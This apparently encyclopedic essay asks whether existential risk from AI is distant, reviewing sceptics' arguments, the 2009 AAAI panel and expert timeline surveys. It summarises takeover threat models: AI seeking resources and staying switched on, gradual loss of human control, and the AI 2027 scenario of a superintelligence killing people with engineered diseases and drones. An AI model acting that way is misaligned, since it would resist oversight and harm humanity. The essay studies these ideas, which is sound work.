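# Existential risk from AI as a distant concern, compared with nuclear technology and biotechnology

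## What it means to call existential risk from AI a distant concern

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The worry is about as old as the computer. The computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. His wartime colleague I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. For most of the time since, researchers have thought such machines were a long way off. Many took that as a reason to leave the subject alone. Others agreed that the machines were far off but still wanted people to take the danger seriously, citing physicists and biologists who had confronted dangers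 from their own work before those dangers were real.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with that risk, describes two ways AI could come to threaten humanity. People might gradually hand over jobs and decisions until they could no longer take them back. Or machines might quickly become far more numerous or capable, for instance because AI systems had taken over the work of improving AI systems, a runaway process that Good called an "intelligence explosion". Neither route requires malice, because extra resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable system with a badly chosen goal would have reason to seek both. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) traces this argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

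### The terms

Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in a paper whose abstract mentions both nuclear holocaust and machine intelligence (Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*). An existential risk is more severe than what Sotala and Yampolskiy call a "catastrophic" risk, one that might do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more. Humanity could recover from a pandemic on that scale and prepare better for the next one, but it could not recover from an existential catastrophe.

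Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their definitions vary. Sotala and Yampolskiy, for example, require human performance across a wide variety of domains, including unfamiliar ones, which rules out a program that only plays chess. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. It matters which of the two a speaker means, because someone can believe that human-level AI is close and that superintelligence will take another century.

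A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist. The best ones give the probability that it will exist by each of several dates, but many well-known forecasts don't. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post that collects the views of prominent researchers, includes the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, with no indication of how sure he was. It also reports that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, liked to answer requests for a date with a range of five to five hundred years.

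A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Uranium enrichment is the standard example, because the same process makes fuel for power stations and, carried further, material for bombs. A government that bans enrichment may therefore lose some electricity, while one that bans nuclear warheads loses none, because warheads are only weapons. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that people use across the whole economy, whether or not it does harm. AI is both dual-use and general-purpose, while uranium enrichment is only dual-use.

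### The argument from distance

Stated in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI able to threaten human survival is decades or more away.
2. A danger that far off needs no attention now.
3. Therefore this danger needs no attention now.

The premise about time and the premise about attention need separate support, and different people have often defended them. Sotala and Yampolskiy list the computer scientists Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore, and the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker, among those who had called AGI remote. A person can hold that opinion without concluding that AGI should be ignored. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann defended the premise about attention, arguing that ethical concern is a scarce resource and that people should not direct it at unlikely futures. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime"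 because it draws attention from more immediate threats. The AI researcher Andrew Ng combined the two premises when he compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

People who call existential risk from AI a distant concern concede that it may need attention later. They argue only that it doesn't need attention now, and their argument no longer holds once superintelligent machines are close. Two other objections would each settle the matter permanently if correct. The physicist David Deutsch holds that superintelligent machines will never exist, because human minds are already universal reasoners. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson holds that the dangers of AGI will be no worse than those of other technologies.

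People who accept both premises regard dangerous AI as distant and ignorable. Those who reject the premise about time regard it as near, and they need not have any opinion about how to treat distant dangers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was an early example. In an interview quoted by Slate Star Codex, he expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would become practically important after that. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI systems kill all humans within ten years above 10 percent.

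The remaining group regards dangerous AI as distant but worth preparing for. They accept that the danger is decades away and deny only that it can therefore be ignored today, so evidence of distance, however good, does not answer them. Slate Star Codex made this point about the press coverage of 2015, in which sceptical researchers kept saying that AI was nowhere near human level and that demands to ban research were foolish. The post agreed with both statements and added that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. This was a little generous to its own side, because the researchers it lists include Legg, who gave a date only ten years away. But the post was right about most of the dispute at the time, because the two camps roughly agreed on the date and disagreed about what to do.

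### A sceptical panel and a patient judge

In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, asked a panel of leading researchers to examine "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety about the long-term future of AI, and to consider whether guidelines or policies might help. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. One group of panelists worked on the pace of progress and the loss of control, another on shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and a third on ethics and law.

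Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), describes overall scepticism among the panelists about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group on pace and control suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention back to shorter-term challenges. Yet the panelists shared a sense that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the full range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to minimise surprises. Only some panelists recommended work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to find out how likely its different versions were. Sotala and Yampolskiy later summarised the panel as finding further research into AGI risk valuable, which is slightly stronger than what Horvitz and Selman wrote. The panel belongs among those who would prepare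 for a distant danger, though its position is close to that of those who would ignore it.

The participants listed on AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* did not all agree. They included Andrew Ng and David McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term control. According to an account that Slate Star Codex quotes, McAllester thought that computers could outthink humans within a couple of decades and would certainly do so eventually.

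After several months of email and telephone calls, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Horvitz and Selman write that the main reason for choosing it was that it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, and Horvitz and Selman also welcomed the symbolism of scientists taking responsibility for their work. They hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the biologists' had been. They saw no further likeness, because the biologists had urgent business, with a moratorium on their experiments and a new power to modify genes, while AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

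*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running project of the same name to the panel. The project's title implies that AI will need monitoring for generations. AAAI returned to the question in a 2025 report on the future of AI research. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists Horvitz among the speakers in the accompanying discussion of AGI.

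The White House took a similar position in a 2016 report. Officials wrote that "prudence dictates some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, but that such concerns should not be the main driver of public policy. They said the best preparation was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems already present. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, reproduces part of the report in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

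*Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), by the American appeals judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, surveys disasters that could end civilisation or worse. MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* collects the book's passages on AI and notes that Posner seemed to know almost none of the earlier writing on the subject, apart from the futurist Ray Kurzweil's. Posner nevertheless thought that robots with more than human intelligence might be "decades, not centuries" away, and that unless people programmed them carefully, they might turn on their makers whether or not they were conscious.

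Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, an often exasperated review, reports that Posner set superintelligent machines aside because only decades of scientific advance could make them a real threat, and gave the detailed treatment to asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner thus counted the same few decades as "soon" when he described the danger but as a reason for delay when he ranked it. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise him, dedicated efforts against the danger can wait, but people should gather more information about it in the meantime. This modest preparation fits his chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, where he writes of catastrophic risks in general that the danger will be greater several decades from now, so there is time to prepare, but "we must begin."

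### Late, unlikely, or beyond present methods

Posner and the AAAI panel both seem to have thought the danger distant, but in different senses. Posner meant that it would come late. He gave no probability, and Bostrom (2009) notes that he described even the overall risk of extinction only as "significant". Horvitz and Selman gave a rough probability ("low likelihood") but no date. Their remark about disappointing progress suggests a third sense, that the techniques researchers had at the time were far from anything dangerous.

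How soon a danger could arrive and how likely it is are separate properties. Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will* quotes Stephen Hawking imagining a message from a superior alien civilisation that says it will arrive in a few decades. Hawking doubts that anyone would reply by offering to leave the lights on. The aliens' arrival is decades away but, if the message is honest, close to certain. A civilisation-threatening asteroid impact is unlikely, but an asteroid that astronomers have not yet found could arrive next year. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates of one such impact in 500,000 years or more, with some models allowing one in 100,000. Even the higher rate gives a chance of only about 0.1 percent per century.

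Remoteness from current methods is also different from remoteness in time. When nobody knows how to build something, someone may find the missing idea in five years or in five hundred, so McCarthy's answer was more serious than it sounds. Even when engineers know exactly how to build a dam, they can still need twenty years to finish it.

One person can consider the danger from AI distant in some of the three senses but not in others. A researcher in 2009 could have believed that no existing technique led to human-level AI, that somebody might well find a better technique within fifteen years, and that machines built with it would very probably do no lasting harm. That researcher would have considered the danger distant in methods and in probability, but perhaps not in time. The danger would have seemed improbable because the machines would probably be safe, which is a different reason from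 doubting that anyone will build them.

The premise about time in the argument from distance is only about dates. In conversation, people often defend it with evidence about methods, and then treat a distant date as if it meant a low probability. Literary Hub describes this last step, in which even people who know AI well tend to hear that superintelligence will not come soon and conclude that it will not come at all.

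## Reasons given for thinking that such AI is far off

People who think dangerous AI is far off usually give one of six reasons. Some point to abilities that machines lack, and others to the gap between doing many separate tasks well and having general intelligence. Some think AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, and a few think superintelligence is impossible. Others argue that people may be slow to use very capable AI, or that even a hostile superintelligence may find it very hard to kill everyone. AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has disproved most of the claims about missing abilities and weakened the arguments about narrow tasks and a missing idea. It has had much less effect on the other three.

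### Missing abilities

For decades, the simplest way to argue that human-level AI was far off was to name something a small child could do and a machine could not. The argument assumes that human-level AI requires common sense, reasoning and the ability to learn from a few examples, that machines lack all three, and that nobody will soon work out how to provide them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued this way for years, sometimes with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, his co-author on *Rebooting AI* (2019).

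In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks explained why people overestimate what AI programs understand. When a person describes a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park, we rightly assume that they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people can eat one. A program could produce the same description without having this knowledge. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell added, in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), that people also misjudge which tasks are hard. They are impressed by chess, which computers mastered early, but take for granted the ability to walk through a crowd. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec.

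Later models overcame many of the failures given as examples. In slides for the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, Marcus said AI still struggled with abstraction and used arithmetic as his illustration. He had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI, could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. (Language models learn patterns from huge amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting the next word.) Scott Alexander recounts the episode in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2022 Alexander expected larger models to get past such failures, and Steven Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 did the sum without trouble. In 2023 Pinker gave a new example, that the models of that time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive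 in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. Astral Codex Ten mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model solved Navier–Stokes, a problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Mathematics and programming are unusual kinds of work, so a test on ordinary freelance jobs is more informative here. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on their own, on real projects that clients had paid professionals to do. They counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in October 2025 matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and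 Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

This record refutes the argument as people made it before 2025. They expected arithmetic, everyday inference and long chains of reasoning to be deep obstacles, and they were wrong. This doesn't mean that human-level AI has arrived, because the best agent still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects. But anyone who argues that human-level AI is far off because certain abilities are missing now needs a new list of those abilities, and the poor record of earlier lists is a reason to be wary of it.

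The sceptics have partly shifted to claiming that machines do not do these things the way people do. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell discusses why AI does not think or reason like humans and how researchers could measure machine cognition better. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), the psychologist Alison Gopnik still lists things AI can't do and explains them with stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. Mitchell may well be right about how machines reason, but the danger depends mainly on what they can do, so a strange method is reassuring only if it fails in the situations that matter.

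Of the older reasons for thinking such AI is far off, the strongest today is that AI needs far more examples than people do to learn. A teenager can learn to drive in hours, while a language model has to be trained on close to all the text on the internet. Yet developers only need to train a model once and can then run as many copies as they have computers for, so a model that learns very slowly can still do a great deal of work.

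### From narrow tasks to general intelligence

Sceptics argued that each AI success comes from a mechanism suited to one kind of task, and that more such successes will never add up to a general intelligence. A chess program that beats the world champion, for example, is no closer to writing a letter. In a 2012 *New Yorker* article, Marcus called deep learning, the method behind today's AI, a better ladder, but added that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon." In a 2021 paper, Mitchell repeated an older joke by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

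Marcus said in a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, that people should stop giving all their attention to language models, because he did not think they were the answer to general intelligence.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argues that believers in superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

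Alexander replies that his argument doesn't need anything so grand. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that models will eventually surpass people. He also defends the idea that intelligence is a general quantity. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds. Alexander sees it across generations of AI too, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without special training in those skills.

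The reply is strong against the old comparison with chess programs, because one model now translates, programs and proves theorems, which sceptics thought an accumulation of narrow successes would not produce. It is weaker as an argument that the remaining gaps will close. Newer models are usually bigger and trained on more material of every kind, so their scores would rise together even if quite separate mechanisms lay behind them. Nearly all the skills Alexander lists are also text-based, so a correlation among them is poor evidence about the ability to run a factory.

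Much of the dispute is about where progress will level off. Alexander accepts that it will, but writes that "we have no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just below human level. He is right that the ladder comparison assumes a known height. A ladder is obviously too short to reach the moon, but nobody knows how far present AI methods can go. That uncertainty also counts against anyone who is sure that they will reach human level.

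### A missing breakthrough

Yann LeCun is the most prominent researcher who still says that present methods will fall short of human-level intelligence. He shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping to develop deep learning, and spent twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta before leaving to start a company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he thinks language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into an industry that counts on language models reaching human-level intelligence, and that "it's complete BS."

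LeCun supports this with a calculation, described in the Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026). A large language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text about a word long, which is nearly all the text publicly available online. At about three bytes each, these tokens amount to nearly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has taken in roughly the same amount of raw data through the eyes alone, having been awake for about 16,000 hours with about two megabytes a second travelling along the optic nerve. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

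The arithmetic is correct, but it does not by itself support the conclusion. Most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats what reached it the second before, so equal numbers of bytes do not mean equal amounts of information. People blind from birth receive none of this visual data and grow up with ordinary human intelligence. The leading companies now also train their models on images and through trial and error on tasks, so a proof that text is insufficient would not show that their programme fails.

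LeCun's better evidence is about the physical world. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he noted that nobody has built a robot that can do a new task without training, or a car that can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, though any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. He proposes "world models", systems that learn how the physical world works, predict the result of each possible action, and choose actions by comparing the predictions. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), adds that he accepts that language models excel at programming and mathematics, and attributes this to the predictable sequences in such tasks.

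That explanation is a little convenient, because few people would have called the solution to a famous open problem a predictable sequence before a machine produced one. A more likely explanation is that computers can check code and many proofs automatically, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from its mistakes. This would still support part of LeCun's argument, because nobody can check a robot's work in a kitchen as easily. The DoNews report of his calculation also mentions a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that language models cannot replace human genius because they cannot make creative leaps. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make this harder to believe, at least in mathematics.

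Even if LeCun is right on every point, dangerous AI would be far from present methods but not necessarily far off in time. AMI Labs has raised over a billion dollars to find the missing idea, and its investors presumably expect that to take less than a century. AI that can solve research problems may also help find it. The need for a breakthrough is therefore evidence of a long wait only if there is also reason to think the breakthrough will be slow to come. The progress of current methods without the new idea has weakened LeCun's case, though his point about the physical world still holds.

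### Whether superintelligence is possible

A panel of the One Hundred Year Study, the monitoring project that grew out of Horvitz's AAAI panel, reported in 2016 that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible." The report gave little argument for its claim that such robots are probably impossible, which is much bolder than the ordinary forecast that none are on the horizon.

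In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell was startled that leading AI researchers would say their own field's stated goal was unachievable. He compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He thinks it unwise to bet against human ingenuity, and recalls how Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power. He also argues that the claim would require human brains to be the best possible thinkers, which would be an odd coincidence, because they are physical objects that evolution produced under tight limits on size and energy.

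David Deutsch compares human minds to general-purpose computers, any of which can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. He thinks that human minds are universal in a similar way, in that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. If so, no mind could understand things that are beyond us in the way that our explanations are beyond chimpanzees. A machine could be faster than a person or remember more, but people can make up the difference by using computers themselves. Deutsch and Steven Pinker discuss AGI and the probability of doom in the Joe Walker Podcast episode *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*.

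Deutsch's argument does not support the idea that human-level AI is far off. He thinks such AI is possible for the same reason, since a universal computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. His argument also does not remove the danger. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do almost three years of thinking in a day, and its owners could run many copies. Whether to call this superintelligence is a question of wording. People could use computers to keep up, but by then the computers would be doing most of the thinking.

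No mathematical result can refute Deutsch, because he never denied that machines could prove theorems. The 2016 panel's "probably" is now much harder to defend, and several of today's sceptics do not share it. Marcus presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, and the physicist Shahin Kaveh, whose essay on extinction appears below, has always assumed that it is possible.

### Slow adoption and the physical world

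A person can accept that capable AI will come early and still expect its effects to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case for this view. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

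*AI as Normal Technology* divides the progress of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a good research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. In slides on the paper, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. Diffusion is slower still, because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

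Brooks included overestimating the speed of deployment among his seven sins of AI prediction. Software companies can replace their products quickly, but machinery is expensive and lasts for decades, so its owners are slow to replace it.

The events of 2026 do not refute most of this. Solved mathematical problems are inventions in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and so are high scores on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real projects but does not require any client to change how they hire. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call it strange that interest in the essay surged after GPT-5, an OpenAI model that disappointed many people in 2025. They say one release should not change anyone's view of the trajectory that much. By the same reasoning, a good release should not either. This position is consistent, but it makes their thesis hard to test. They acknowledge in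 the guide that opposing worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

Some critics have not addressed the mechanism. The 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's piece remains popular mainly because people, including the essay's author, want it to be true. That may explain the piece's popularity, but it is not evidence about how quickly law firms change.

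A better objection is that AI may become dangerous without spreading across the economy. If people lose control gradually, the danger can grow only as fast as adoption, so slow adoption means a longer wait. But a faster disaster could involve far fewer people, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, without waiting for other businesses to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion is therefore much more useful for predicting when AI will transform ordinary work than for predicting when a single laboratory might lose control of a system.

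Ege Erdil, who worked on AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI, also expects a long wait but disagrees with them about how it will end. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives a median estimate of about twenty years until remote work is fully automated, which he notes most people would find quite aggressive. He sees no trend that requires AI to automate everything in two or three years, and he expects Moravec's paradox to be a serious problem for AI agents. He also doubts that AI could improve itself explosively through better software without more chips and experiments.

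On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, reject the idea of an intelligence explosion but are convinced that explosive economic growth will come. The word "normal" is a poor fit for the world they expect, which stays recognisable for a couple of decades and then changes very fast.

Erdil's forecast is about capability as well as adoption, so the Remote Labor Index counts against it. An agent matches professionals on 41 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent thirteen months earlier. That is far more than one would expect near the start of a twenty-year process. The forecast could still come true, because a freelance project has a clear brief and an end, while most jobs consist of vaguer duties that continue for years, and the last tenth of the work may take longer than everything before it. The index doesn't bear on his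 separate argument about chips and experiments.

### The difficulty of killing everyone

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus (2026) replied in a blog post, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to human extinction. He says he has never seen people who believe in this outcome explain it with any sophistication, and that they seem to know nothing about how war works.

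In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Marshall agrees that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields they expect it to come from. Marcus, who shares this scepticism, still calls the rest of Coxon's account a "disconcerting (and plausible)" picture of how people in two leading laboratories think.

Sceptics most often attack the scenario in *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels until people get in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through the major cities, sets them off with a chemical spray, and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with this passage. He had already called most such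 scenarios preposterous in his September letter.

Pinker used to argue mainly from motive. In its introduction to him, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his objection that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when the urge to dominate comes from the evolution of one species of primate. This doesn't answer Omohundro's argument that a machine would seek resources because they help with almost any goal. The November essay also makes a more practical point. According to Robbins's (2026) satire on the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker regards AI's reliance on people for chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand the power over.

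In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), Kaveh complains that writers spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science of a hostile superintelligence but only two or three vague paragraphs on how it would kill people. He says they treat the world like a chess game, in which one can be sure the better player will win without knowing how. In the physical world, he argues, hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time however clever the planner is, and preparations for a simultaneous worldwide attack are very hard to hide.

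This argument is persuasive for 2030. An engineered disease might avoid the need to haul material, but a machine that killed the people who run its power stations would soon stop working. It would need robots that could mine, build and repair without human help, and nobody has those. AI's abilities in mathematics and programming in 2026 do not affect this argument.

This dependence protects people only while it lasts, and companies have strong commercial reasons to end it by automating mines, factories and power stations. If Erdil is right, they will do so within a few decades. The bottlenecks Kaveh describes mostly limit speed, so his "probably ever" needs further argument. Other scenarios also remain possible even if *AI 2027* is unrealistic. A Lawfare review of a book by the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treats it as an unsettled question whether a hostile AI would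 succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Extinction is also only one kind of existential catastrophe. A system that took permanent control but kept people alive to run the power stations would satisfy every constraint Kaveh and Pinker mention, and humanity would still have lost its long-term potential.

Neither Kaveh nor Marcus concludes that the subject can wait. Kaveh says his essay is not an argument against understanding AI better before developing it much further. Marcus writes that he doesn't believe machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", and that his disagreement with Coxon is partly about timing. A government deciding how much to spend on safeguards would need to know whether "anytime soon" means five years or fifty.

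## What forecasts say about the date, and how far they can be trusted

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level range from next year to well beyond 2100. Some researchers make these forecasts by surveying AI experts and combining the answers. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus let anyone submit probabilities and publish a combined estimate. Other forecasters extend a trend, such as the growing length of the software tasks that AI can finish, until it reaches something they count as human level. And many people, including the heads of AI companies, just say what they expect. All of these methods depend on judgement, because even with a smooth trend, someone has to decide which point on it counts as human level.

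In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from the valley, but as they climb through thickening mist they find it hard to say when they entered it. Ord mentions a *Nature* article from the month before, which argued that existing AI already met its definition of AGI. He would set the bar a bit higher.

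### Fifty years of asking researchers

In about 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of those who answered expected it to take fifty years or more. About half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over thought the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In 2006, at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 percent of 123 participants said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said that machines never would.

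Both polls appear in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom ran their own poll in 2012 and 2013, defining "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could match or beat a typical person in most professions. They wrote to 549 people and received 170 replies. The median respondent gave such a machine a 50 percent chance of existing by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075.

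*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI and might be expected to favour early dates. The criticism is fair, but counting only the leading experts moves the median by just a decade, to 2050. Müller and Bostrom had picked these 29 from the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

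The research project AI Impacts has since run a much larger series of surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. They use the same term, high-level machine intelligence, but define it more strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

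| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 (looser definition) | not asked |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 respondents in 2016 were 21 percent of the researchers contacted. The combined date from another team's survey in late 2019, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), was also 2060. That team asked some of the 2016 respondents again, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Researchers' expectations therefore hardly changed over six years, despite rapid progress in deep learning.

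Researchers' forecasts moved by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, point to the year's events, including the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but found that this made no notable difference. The questions were almost identical, so researchers really had changed their minds.

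It is less clear that they had good reasons for the change. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. Changes that small don't easily explain a jump of thirteen years, so part of the jump was probably due to a change of mood. But ChatGPT also gave people a reason to think that a single system could learn many different jobs, which forecasts for separate tasks don't capture well.

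AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and received 1,580 responses. It titled the results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### One question, two answers

In 2023 the dates in the two right-hand columns of the table were 69 years apart, though they ought to be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people.

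Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents expected full automation of occupations to come later than automation of tasks. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Working through these examples may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to, or may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

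People can therefore quote either 2116 or 2047 from the same survey, depending on whether they want a distant date or a nearer one. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement. Combining them is more honest than choosing one, but an average of two inconsistent answers is not obviously closer to the truth than either.

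A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within fixed periods, such as ten, twenty and fifty years. It asked the other half for the years in which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The first group put a 50 percent chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away.

By comparison, bias in who replies seems a minor problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Only 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence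 eleven years earlier than others did. A more representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, advises treating the answers as rough estimates.

### Forecasting without feedback

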